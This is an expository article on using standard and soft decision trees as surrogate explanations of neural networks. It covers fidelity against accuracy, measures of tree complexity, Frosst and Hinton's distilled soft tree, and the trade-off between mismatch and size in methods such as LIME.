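# Surrogate complexity and human interpretability: standard and soft decision trees as explanations of neural networks

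## Surrogate models, fidelity and ways to count complexity

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a more complicated one, so that people can read the simple model instead. The complicated model is usually a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using thousands or even billions of numerical weights. Reading those weights explains almost nothing. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction, but it may not behave like the network. A larger tree can usually match the network more closely, but it is also harder to read.

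In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) count surrogates among the tools for explaining a model after training, as opposed to models that people can read directly. They warn that such explanations can mislead.

### Training a surrogate

To build a surrogate, a researcher feeds a set of inputs to the network, records its outputs, and fits the simpler model to those input-output pairs. This step does not use the correct answers. If the network labels a sick patient healthy, the surrogate is trained to label that patient healthy too.

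In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a trained network with a decision tree. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle that can label any input, including inputs nobody ever collected. Every question in a tree splits the data into smaller groups, so an ordinary algorithm chooses the questions near the bottom from only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating extra examples that fit the answers so far and labeling them with the network. It considers at least 1,000 examples before it chooses a question, whereas one of the datasets in the experiments had only 303 heart patients. Because the algorithm draws the value of each variable separately, the extra examples may describe patients unlike any real one.

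To choose where to grow the tree next, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each point in the tree by the share of those on which the tree and the network still disagree, then picks the point with the highest score. A point that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A point that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and goes first. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 questions, since in some domains a faithful tree would have to be very large.

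The surrogate also depends on which outputs the researcher records. A classification network normally computes a probability for each class before it outputs a single label. Two loan applicants with approval probabilities of 51% and 99% both get the label "approve," so training a surrogate on labels alone discards the difference between them. Distillation, which means training one model on the output probabilities of another, preserves that difference.

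### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the network over all inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. For example, a local surrogate might imitate the network for one loan applicant and for hypothetical applicants with slightly different incomes and debts. LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits local surrogates.

A single simple model for the whole domain can smooth away regions where the network behaves differently, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) points out. A local surrogate avoids this by covering only part of the domain, but its user then needs to know where that part ends. The same survey recommends reporting how the neighborhood was drawn and for what fraction of test cases the local fit was acceptable.

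### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's. For classification, the usual measure is the share of test inputs on which the two agree. For numerical outputs such as prices, a common choice is R², which Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, applies to a network f and a surrogate g like this:

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

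A surrogate that matches the network perfectly has a fidelity of 1. One that always returns the network's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the network's price estimates have a standard deviation of $10,000 and the surrogate's root-mean-square error is $4,000, the ratio of mean squared error to variance is 0.16 and the fidelity is 0.84.

A catalog from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists other measures: squared error, correlation, several distances between outputs, and, for imbalanced data, fidelity computed separately for each class. If a network flags 1% of payments as fraud, a surrogate that never flags anything has an overall fidelity of 99%, even though it misses every payment the network flags.

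Papers measure local fidelity even less consistently. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² within the neighborhood of the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root-mean-square error, where lower is better, on 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius. Scores like these depend on the size of the neighborhood, so comparing them across papers requires checking it first.

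Accuracy, by contrast, measures agreement with the true answers. The table below shows ten invented loan applicants who either repaid (R) or defaulted (D), with the predictions of a network and two surrogates.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | D | | |
| Network | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | D | R | R | 6/10 | |
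| Surrogate A | R | R | D | D | D | D | D | D | R | R | 5/10 | 9/10 |
| Surrogate B | D | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | D | 9/10 | 5/10 |

A lender would prefer surrogate B, but explaining why the network predicted a default for applicant 4 requires surrogate A, which reproduces all four of the network's mistakes, where B reproduces none. People often use explanations to find errors, so *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts lists of rules from networks, reports fidelity on the network's mistakes separately.

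With two classes, a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ only so much. If the network's accuracy is a and the surrogate's fidelity is f, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|. When a and f are both 95%, the surrogate is at least 90% accurate. The network in the table is only 60% accurate, so a surrogate as unusual as B is possible.

In practice, a surrogate's fidelity to the network can be higher or lower than its accuracy on the task. On the heart-disease data, Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and were right on 81.8%. On a DNA-sequence task, the trees agreed with the network on 85.7% and were right on 87.6%.

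Eshbaugh found a sharper split between fidelity and accuracy in data on medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate, which is a weighted sum of the variables, matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, its R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. In a second test, on California house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 for both the middle 80% of incomes and the top 10%, even though the surrogate made larger errors than the network in the middle group and smaller errors in the top group.

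### Standard trees and soft trees

A standard decision tree compares one variable with one threshold at each step. Take a small tree for loans:

- Is the applicant's income above $30,000? If not, refuse. If so, go on.
- Is the existing debt below $10,000? If so, approve. If not, go on.
- Has the applicant held the current job for more than five years? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

An applicant with an income of $42,000, debts of $15,000 and two years in the job goes through all three tests and is refused. This sequence of tests is the applicant's path, and it ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) treats each path as an if-then rule, so a tree has exactly as many rules as leaves.

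A soft tree has the same branching layout as a standard tree, but each node sends the input down both branches, with probabilities that usually come from a weighted sum of all the variables. Its prediction is typically an average of all the leaves' predictions, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

### Counting complexity

The loan tree is small, but its size can be measured in several ways. The averages below assume that 40% of applicants stop at the income test, 30% at the debt test and 30% at the job test.

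| Count | Meaning | Loan tree |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Tests on the longest path | 3 |
| Leaves | End points, one rule each | 4 |
| Nodes | Tests plus leaves | 7 |
| Average path length | Tests that a typical input meets | 1.9 |
| Distinct variables | Different variables on a path | 3 at most |
| Numbers per test | Weights and thresholds in one test | 1 |

The last row separates standard trees from trees with weighted splits, which test a sum such as 0.3 × age + 0.7 × blood pressure against a threshold. With ten variables, each weighted split has ten weights and a threshold, so a path of three tests contains 33 numbers, compared with three in a standard tree.

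Zhang and Gionis (2022), in *Regularized impurity reduction*, say that the number of nodes matters to someone who wants to inspect the entire tree, while depth and path length matter to someone who wants to follow a single decision. Even a global surrogate can serve a reader who only looks at one path. Zhang and Gionis prefer the average path length, weighting each input by how often it occurs, because a few unusual cases may need many tests however good the tree is.

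Which of two trees is simpler can depend on the count used. For example, a tree that works like a checklist might have five tests in a row and six leaves, with each test sending half of the remaining inputs to a leaf. Its depth is 5, but an input goes through only 1.9 tests on average. A fully branched tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, and every input goes through three tests. The full tree is simpler by depth, but the checklist is simpler by number of leaves, number of nodes or average path length.

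The same thing happens with trees learned from real data. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) built trees whose tests can have up to four outcomes instead of two, in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*. These were predictive trees, not surrogates, but the counting works the same way. Across 21 datasets, the multi-branching trees averaged 2.95 tests per prediction and 20.6 leaves, while trees from CART, a classic tree-learning algorithm, averaged 3.42 tests and 10.3 leaves.

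Counting the variables in a rule can give a different result from counting its tests, because a path can test the same variable more than once. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) shows two trees of equal size and similar accuracy for the same data. In one, the rule for a large group of cases puts conditions on three variables. In the other, the rule for a similarly large group with the same prediction only requires one variable to lie between −0.01 and 0.03. Checking that range still takes two tests, one for each end, but a person has only one variable to think about.

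Craven and Shavlik encountered the problem of complicated tests early on. A single TREPAN test can check whether at least two out of three conditions hold, and they counted such a test as three symbols. On congressional voting records, TREPAN's trees had 11.2 tests on average, against 20.1 for C4.5, another standard algorithm. Counted in symbols, TREPAN's trees were slightly larger, at 20.8 against 20.1, because of the extra conditions inside their tests.

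None of these counts works well across different types of model. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) proposes "decision complexity," the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. A linear model scores one per variable, plus perhaps one for a constant, and a neural network scores one per connection. A tree scores one per node, so the loan tree scores 7. That seems high, because no applicant passes through more than three tests and a leaf.

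### What people can do with a model

These measures don't capture how well a person can use the tree. Simulatability comes closest to measuring this directly. It is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input, using the model or its explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict version, in which a person steps through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that for trees this could refer to the size of the whole model or the length of one path, and that model size can grow much faster than path length. He also denies that trees are interpretable by nature, since a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

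There is no standard test. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), one earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the model's output, while the paper's own survey scored correct answers to multiple-choice questions. In *ConSim* (2025), participants, who can be humans or language models, get a description of the task, study examples of the model's predictions, and then guess its predictions on new inputs.

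When people use a surrogate, it matters whether they are supposed to simulate the surrogate or the network. Someone who follows surrogate A in the loan table without a mistake gets the surrogate right in all ten cases but the network in only nine. The remaining error comes from the surrogate's imperfect fidelity, so making the surrogate easier to read would not fix it.

Interpretability has no agreed measure, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) lists the formal conditions for it as an open question. In practice, researchers count a model's parts. Craven and Shavlik did so because they found comprehensibility "problematic to measure." Three decades later, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, relied on tree size and similar proxies because so much of interpretability depends on subjective judgment. Park and colleagues acknowledge that neither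 path length nor leaf count establishes that a human can interpret a tree.

Results from experiments with people therefore need to be interpreted in light of the task. A customer contesting a refused loan needs only the path that led to the refusal. An auditor checking the bank's whole policy for discrimination has to examine every path, so a tree that suits the customer may not suit the auditor.

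## How a standard tree and a soft tree explain one prediction

A standard tree explains a prediction by the path that led to it. The applicant whom the loan tree refused can check each of the three tests on that path. The applicant can also see from the path what would have changed the outcome. With debts of $9,000 instead of $15,000, the same person would have gotten the loan. Facts not tested on the path, such as the applicant's age, made no difference.

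A soft tree does not follow a single path to a prediction, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose which part of the tree to look at.

### Frosst and Hinton's soft tree

The best-known soft tree comes from Frosst and Hinton (2017), who wanted to explain a network's decisions without having to explain its internal units. Their paper is *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. A network builds each layer of features from the layer before. A person can tell what activates a unit in the first layer and how a unit in the last layer affects the output, but the effect of a unit in between depends on all the other units in its layer. Networks also rely on many weak regularities in the data, and nothing inside a network separates the real ones from accidents of the training set.

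Frosst and Hinton therefore trained a tree to produce outputs similar to a neural network's. They argue that the tree relies on hierarchical decisions instead of hierarchical features. Each test works directly on the input, so a person can study it without first interpreting the output of another test. They also see an advantage over local surrogates such as LIME, which need a new model for every region of interest.

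At each node, the tree multiplies every input variable by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here x is the input, w is the node's list of weights, which Frosst and Hinton call a filter, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Frosst and Hinton added the factor β to make the rise steeper and avoid very soft decisions. If w·x + b is 0.4, the input goes right with probability 0.60 when β is 1, and with probability 0.98 when β is 10.

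A unit in a network's first layer can compute exactly the same formula, so the tree is made of the kind of unit that Frosst and Hinton consider easiest to understand, with no further layers on top. Their argument depends on people being able to understand a weighted sum of all the inputs. The paper illustrates this with pictures but does not test it on readers.

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it. Each leaf's class probabilities are fixed after training, so the input affects only the probability of reaching each leaf.

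### Three predictions from one tree

Suppose a soft tree for loans has three decision nodes and four leaves. The root sends one applicant right with probability 0.6, its left child sends the applicant right with probability 0.9, and its right child does so with probability 0.55.

| Leaf, from the left | Branches | Probability of reaching it | Default probability in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
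| 2 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

Li, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Neural Trees*, describe three ways to get a prediction from such a tree:

- Average all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them. This gives 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.561.
- Use only the most probable leaf. This is leaf 2, which gives 0.2.
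- Follow the likelier branch at each node. This leads right twice, to leaf 4, which gives 0.8.

A lender who refuses anyone with a default probability above 50% would refuse this applicant under the first and third methods and approve them under the second. The methods give different results because the right half of the tree receives more probability than the left but splits it almost evenly between two leaves, so neither leaf has as much as leaf 2.

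Frosst and Hinton use the most probable leaf for the prediction. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate in their tests, but explaining the average means covering the filters at every node, and the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. They say the explanation for the most probable leaf is just the list of filters on its path and the yes-or-no decision at each one.

That list can omit information needed to confirm that the chosen leaf is the most probable. In the example, the path to leaf 2 goes left at the root, even though the root sends more of the probability right, so a person who followed the likelier direction there would head toward the wrong leaf. The two filters on the path are enough to calculate leaf 2's probability of 0.36, but not to show that no other leaf has a higher one. That also requires the third filter and, in a deep tree, may require many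 others.

The problem disappears when the routing is sharp. A leaf with more than half of the probability must be the most probable one, and following the likelier branch at each node leads to it. The average is also close to that leaf's prediction, because the two can differ by at most the probability that went to other leaves. In a tree of depth 8, however, sharp routing requires a very high probability at each node. If the likelier branch has a probability of 0.9 at all eight nodes on a path, the leaf receives only 43% of the probability, compared with 92% if each branch has a probability of 0.99. Frosst and Hinton do not report how much probability their most probable leaves received.

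### Training on the network's outputs

Standard algorithms choose a tree's tests one at a time. Frosst and Hinton instead fix the depth in advance and adjust all the weights together by gradient descent, taking many small steps that each reduce the error. This requires soft routing because when a hard threshold moves slightly, usually no training example changes sides, so the error stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation* (Mao et al., 2025) describes soft trees as an approximation to hard decisions.

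The error that training reduces is called the loss. Frosst and Hinton describe theirs as the cross entropy between each leaf and the target distribution, weighted by the leaf's path probability. (Cross entropy is a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another.) The formula printed in their paper does not match this description. It takes the logarithm of a sum that can never be positive, because every term in it contains the logarithm of a probability, and such a logarithm is undefined. The loss that their wording describes is:

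L(x) = − Σ over leaves ℓ of P_ℓ(x) × Σ over classes k of T_k log Q_ℓ,k

P_ℓ(x) is the probability that input x reaches leaf ℓ, T_k is the target probability of class k, and Q_ℓ,k is the leaf's probability for that class.

This loss compares the target with each leaf separately, not with the average of the leaves. Suppose the target probability of default is 0.5, and the tree sends the applicant with equal probability to two leaves whose default probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Their average equals the target, but the loss is 1.20. If both leaves had a default probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, the lowest possible for this target. Training therefore favors leaves that predict well by themselves, which suits Frosst and Hinton's choice to use only one leaf.

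They also added a penalty to keep the tree balanced. Without it, some nodes ended up sending nearly everything to one side. At that point σ is almost flat, and gradient descent hardly moves. For each node i, the penalty uses α_i, the average probability of going right, where inputs count in proportion to their probability of reaching the node:

C = − λ Σ over nodes i of (0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i))

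The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A node with α = 0.5 adds 0.69λ, which is the minimum, and a node with α = 0.9 adds 1.20λ. A node can route every input decisively and still add only the minimum if it sends half of the inputs left and the other half right.

An even split makes less sense near the bottom of the tree, where a node may have to separate two classes of very different sizes. Frosst and Hinton got better accuracy when they halved the penalty at each level down. They also estimated α at the lower nodes from a longer run of recent training batches, because fewer inputs reach those nodes.

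### Accuracy in 2017

Frosst and Hinton tried their tree on three datasets. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits. Connect4 contains positions from the board game, and the tree predicts who will win. Letter contains numerical measurements of printed capital letters.

| Task | Depth | Tree without distillation | Tree with distillation | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
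| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation improved the tree's accuracy on all three datasets. It closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on the digits, but only about a sixth on Letter. For Connect4, Frosst and Hinton cite an earlier tree trained by gradient descent, which reached 76.50% accuracy at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20.

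A public reimplementation, *distill nn tree*, found a larger gain on the digits, from 80.88% to 90.71% with a tree of depth 4. Its developer did not search thoroughly for the best training settings, so the gain may be large partly because the baseline was weak.

All of these figures are accuracies, and Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that good performance does not prove that a distilled model matches the original. But the accuracies do limit the possible fidelity. If the tree and the network were tested on the same images, both were right, and so agreed, on at least 95.97% of the digits. They disagreed on at least 2.45%, where only one was right. The digit tree's fidelity is therefore between 95.97% and 97.55%. The same calculation gives a range of 76.9% to 85.1% for Letter. It can't be done for Connect4,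 because the network's accuracy is missing.

The digit tree is also not a pure surrogate, because its training targets combined the network's predictions with the true labels. Where the network is wrong, training on the true labels can make the tree more accurate but lower its fidelity to the network.

### Three differences between the trees

Frosst and Hinton's tree differs from a standard tree in three ways. Its tests use a weighted sum of variables instead of a single variable, its routing is probabilistic instead of deterministic, and its leaves can be averaged instead of used one at a time. Earlier soft trees usually had all three features, so it is easy to treat them as a single difference.

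Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, used weighted sums, soft routing and averaging. They chose soft routing for a statistical reason: a hard split fits each region only to the examples inside it, so the result depends heavily on a few examples, whereas a soft split also uses examples from neighboring regions. Their leaves contained small models, called experts, that computed a prediction from the input. Frosst and Hinton replaced the experts with fixed probabilities, which they jokingly called "bigots" because they are the same for every input. This makes the tree much easier to describe. With 784 pixels and ten digits, a linear expert would need 7,850 numbers, whereas a fixed leaf needs ten.

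Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, softened the splits of a CART tree and then adjusted them all together. They described the result as easily interpretable. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001), in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, conceded that a version with a linear model in each leaf loses some interpretability, since no single leaf determines a prediction. In their description, softening turns a threshold into a band. Inputs outside the band go almost entirely down one branch, and both branches matter only for inputs inside it.

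İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın (2012), in *Soft Decision Trees*, grew their trees one node at a time. Each new test started as a good one-variable split, and gradient descent then gave weights to the other variables. On each of ten numerical prediction tasks, the soft trees had significantly fewer nodes than standard trees. İrsoy and colleagues argue that the smaller size makes up for the more complicated tests and for having to visit every path.

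Whether a soft tree is simpler than a standard tree depends on the number of variables. On California house prices, the soft tree had one test and the standard tree had about a hundred. This data has eight variables, so the soft tree's one weighted test contains only nine numbers, and the soft tree was simpler. On the musk data, a classification task about molecules, the soft tree had about ten tests and the standard tree again had about a hundred. But musk has 166 variables, so the soft tree's tests contain about 1,750 numbers, compared with about 100 thresholds in the standard tree. The standard tree was also more accurate on musk, at 94.6% against 92.3%.

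The type of test and the type of routing are independent choices:

| | Certain routing | Probabilistic routing |
|---|---|---|
| One variable per test | Standard trees such as CART | Linero and Yang |
| Weighted sum per test | Linear discriminant trees | İrsoy and colleagues; Frosst and Hinton |

İrsoy and colleagues included linear discriminant trees in their classification experiments, and their results on the twonorm dataset help separate the effect of the weighted sum from that of soft routing. The standard tree had 429 nodes and 87.6% accuracy, while the soft tree had 41 nodes and 97.9% accuracy. The linear discriminant tree reached 98.0% with three nodes, which means a single test. The advantage over the standard tree on this dataset came from the weighted sum, and soft routing added nothing. On the ringnorm dataset, the linear discriminant tree had four nodes but only 77.3% accuracy,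 while the two larger trees reached 88% to 89%.

*Bayesian Regression Tree Ensembles that Adapt to Smoothness and Sparsity* (Linero and Yang, 2017) uses the opposite combination. Each test has one variable, a cut point and a bandwidth that controls how gradually the routing changes. For example, if a debt test had a cut point of $10,000 and a bandwidth of $1,000, an applicant with debts of $10,500 would go to the high-debt side with probability 0.62, and one with debts of $15,000 with probability 0.99. A person can still read such a test as a statement about debt, with some vagueness around the threshold. Linero and Yang normally combine many of these trees, but they show that a single one can follow a straight line or a smooth wave almost exactly, where a standard tree needs many leaves.

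Averaging can give a different result from the other two ways of making a prediction only when the routing is probabilistic. If every node sends the input entirely one way, one leaf has a probability of 1 and all three ways give the same result.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) treat weighted sums and smooth routing as two separate obstacles to reading a soft tree. Removing one leaves the other in place. For example, a node whose weights are almost all zero still sends each input down both branches. They remove both obstacles after training, which can reduce accuracy.

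A node can also test some of the variables, rather than just one or all of them. In *Regularizing Soft Decision Trees*, Yıldız and Alpaydın added penalties on the weights and compared two kinds on 27 datasets. An L1 penalty tends to push some weights to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the test. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights but normally keeps all the variables. Both produced trees with fewer nodes and similar accuracy. L2 worked slightly better, although L1 would help readers more.

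Distillation does not depend on any of these choices. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) changed how a standard tree chooses its splits so that it could learn from a network's probabilities. They kept the routing certain, so each input still follows a single path. Their trees also had fewer nodes than ordinary ones.

### Counting the numbers in an explanation

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a weighted test on it has 784 weights and a constant, or 785 numbers. A tree of depth 8 with every branch filled in has 255 tests and 256 leaves. The table shows how much each kind of explanation contains, excluding the predictions in the leaves.

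| Test | Explanation covers | Tests | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, hard | One path | 8 | 8 |
| One pixel, soft | One path | 8 | 16 |
| One pixel, soft | All leaves | 255 | 510 |
| Weighted sum, hard or soft | One path | 8 | 6,280 |
| Weighted sum, soft | All leaves | 255 | 200,175 |

The standard tree's explanation is at most eight pairs of a pixel and a threshold. Soft routing adds one number, the bandwidth β, to a one-pixel test. It adds none to a weighted sum, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten has the same effect as setting β to 10. Averaging the leaves makes the explanation about 32 times as long. Using a weighted sum lengthens it by far the most, because each threshold becomes 785 numbers.

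Two trees of the same depth can therefore give explanations of very different sizes. Frosst and Hinton use only the path to the most probable leaf, which reduces the soft tree's explanation from 200,175 numbers to 6,280, but this is still 785 times the size of the standard tree's path.

These counts are a poor measure of how informative an explanation is. The standard tree's path for a handwritten 3 might check that one pixel near the middle is dark, that another near the edge is light, and so on for six more. Anyone can verify these facts, but they don't describe the shape of a 3. A soft tree's filter contains far more numbers, but a reader may see the shape in it at a glance.

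### Filters as pictures

A digit filter has one weight for each pixel, so it can be displayed as a 28 × 28 image. Ink pushes the input toward the right branch where the weights are positive and toward the left branch where they are negative. Frosst and Hinton display a tree of depth 4 this way. At one of its lowest nodes, the only likely digits left are 3 and 8, and the filter has two strong areas where extra ink would join the open ends of a 3 to make an 8. A viewer can see these two areas without reading any of the 784 weights.

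However, this tree has only 15 filters, while the tree with the best digit result, 96.76% accuracy, had depth 8 and up to 255 filters. The reimplemented tree of depth 4 reached 90.71%.

The same approach works for Connect4, because each weight belongs to a square on the board. In Frosst and Hinton's tree, the first filter separates games with pieces on the edges from games with pieces in the center. They conclude that these two types of game develop differently enough that the tree benefits from separating them at the root. They may be right, but the split could also partly reflect the balance penalty, which pushes the tree toward even splits and is strongest at the root. The paper does not compare this split with the one a tree without the penalty would choose. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) inspected filters in a similar way after distilling soft trees from a network that plays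 a Mario video game.

Pictures of filters work best when the same position means the same thing in every input. MNIST digits are centered and similar in size, but a bird's head can be almost anywhere in a photograph, so the weight of a pixel has no stable meaning. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) uses a different test for such photographs. Each node holds a small image patch, such as a red chest, and the probability of going right depends on how closely any part of the photograph resembles it. On a dataset of 200 bird species, an image goes through about eight of these tests on average. The viewer sees a sharp color patch instead of a blurry filter. But a neural network inside the tree measures the resemblance, so the patch does not show whether the color, the texture or something else decided the match.

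Pictures of the weights don't help with tabular data, because columns such as age, income and blood pressure have no natural positions. Reordering the columns would completely change the picture without changing the tree's predictions. Frosst and Hinton say they focused on spatial data for the sake of visualization, and they show no filters for Letter. Each letter has 16 measurements, so a path of nine tests contains only 153 numbers, about a fortieth as many as the digit path, but a reader would still have to go through them as numbers.

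The usual substitute is a list of the largest weights. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) displays a tree for heart failure data with only the most heavily weighted variables at each node. Such a list is shorter, but it can suggest the wrong branch. Suppose a node uses 20 variables, and the three on the list contribute +0.8 to a patient's sum. If the other 17 contribute −0.1 each, the total is −0.9. A reader using only the list would calculate a 0.69 probability that the patient goes right, when the actual probability is 0.29. The ranking also depends on units. A weight on income is a thousand times larger when income is in thousands of dollars than when it is in dollars, so comparing weights requires putting the variables on a common scale.

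Shamir's results also suggest that a table may not need so many weighted sums. The soft trees had a maximum depth of three, so each could contain up to seven weighted tests. Logistic regression, which uses a single weighted sum, predicted as well as the soft trees or slightly better on six of the seven clinical datasets.

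## Why explanation methods favour small surrogates, and the objections

Many methods for building surrogates minimise the sum of the surrogate's mismatch with the network and a complexity penalty that grows with the surrogate's size. A sufficiently small surrogate can therefore be chosen over a larger one that matches the network more closely.

### Trading mismatch against size

The best-known version comes from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME's explanation of an input x is:

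ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)]

- f is the network, or any other model that needs explaining.
- G is a family of simple models, such as decision trees or linear models, and g is one of them.
- π_x gives more weight to inputs close to x.
- L is the mismatch between f and g, using those weights.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, for example the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model.
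- "argmin" means the candidate with the lowest total, which becomes the explanation ξ(x).

To estimate L, LIME creates variations of x, runs the network on them and adds up the squared differences between the network's outputs and the surrogate's. It weights each squared difference by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variation's distance from x and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. A variation at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.

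The formula has no separate weight for complexity, so Ω has to include one. Suppose Ω is λ times the depth of a tree, and L is the share of nearby inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. Of two candidate trees, one has a depth of 3 and disagrees with the network on 10% of these inputs, and the other has a depth of 8 and disagrees on 4%.

| Candidate | Mismatch | Total if λ = 0.005 | Total if λ = 0.012 | Total if λ = 0.02 |
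|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 3 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.160 |
| Depth 8 | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.136 | 0.200 |

The deeper tree scores better if λ is below 0.012, and the shallower tree if it is above. At 0.012, an extra level has to remove 1.2 percentage points of disagreement to offset its penalty. The right λ depends on how much trouble an extra level causes the reader, so it can't be determined from the data.

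In practice, LIME uses a hard limit. Ω is zero for a linear model with at most K variables and infinite for a larger one, which rules out a model with K + 1 variables however well it matches the network. Similarly, a depth limit of 5 would rule out the deeper of the two trees above, even if the shallow one had a mismatch of 40%. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 for their image examples and left how to vary it to future work. Craven and Shavlik's cap of 15 questions limited the size of a global surrogate in the same way.

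Other global methods use a gradual penalty. *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (2019) builds a set of if-then rules and maximizes its fidelity minus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, every rule in the best set must improve fidelity by at least one percentage point, because otherwise deleting it would raise the score. A rule that applies to only 0.5% of applicants can't improve fidelity that much, so the surrogate will leave it out, even if the network treats everyone in that group differently from other applicants.

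A method can also fix the fidelity and minimize the size. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), the user sets a minimum fidelity for each rule, and the algorithm looks for as few rules as possible. Raising the minimum makes the surrogate larger. Each rule needs more conditions to be reliable, and a rule with more conditions covers fewer cases, so covering the data takes more rules.

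A better layout can spare the reader some of this complexity. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) nests rules inside other rules. For example, an outer rule might select applicants under 30, and the rules inside it would describe how the network treats them. A reader interested in one group can go straight to its rules. In an ordinary list of "if, else if" rules, a rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, so understanding the tenth rule requires reading the first nine.

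### Reasons to accept a worse match

Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Even so, a tree without a size limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, as Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability*. A surrogate could therefore reach 100% fidelity on its training inputs by giving almost every input its own leaf, but it would then be useless as an explanation.

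Size matters most to someone who has to check the whole surrogate. A tree with every branch filled in has 8 leaves at depth 3, 64 at depth 6 and 1,024 at depth 10. If an auditor needs two minutes to check the rule at each leaf, these trees take 16 minutes, about two hours and about 34 hours respectively. Billa and colleagues limited the trees in their benchmark to a depth of 6 because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

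Another argument for small surrogates comes from the limits of working memory. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) justifies sparse models by saying that people can handle at most 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once. The number comes from George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which found that people can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, lowered the estimate to about four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

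Neither number translates directly into a maximum depth. Someone following a path on paper deals with one test at a time and can forget each one after answering it. The limit matters more for seeing how the tests work together, such as whether a high income makes up for a short time in the job. How many tests fit within the limit also depends on the reader, because Miller and Cowan counted meaningful groups, or chunks. A doctor may treat four abnormal blood values as one chunk, kidney failure, where a patient sees four separate numbers.

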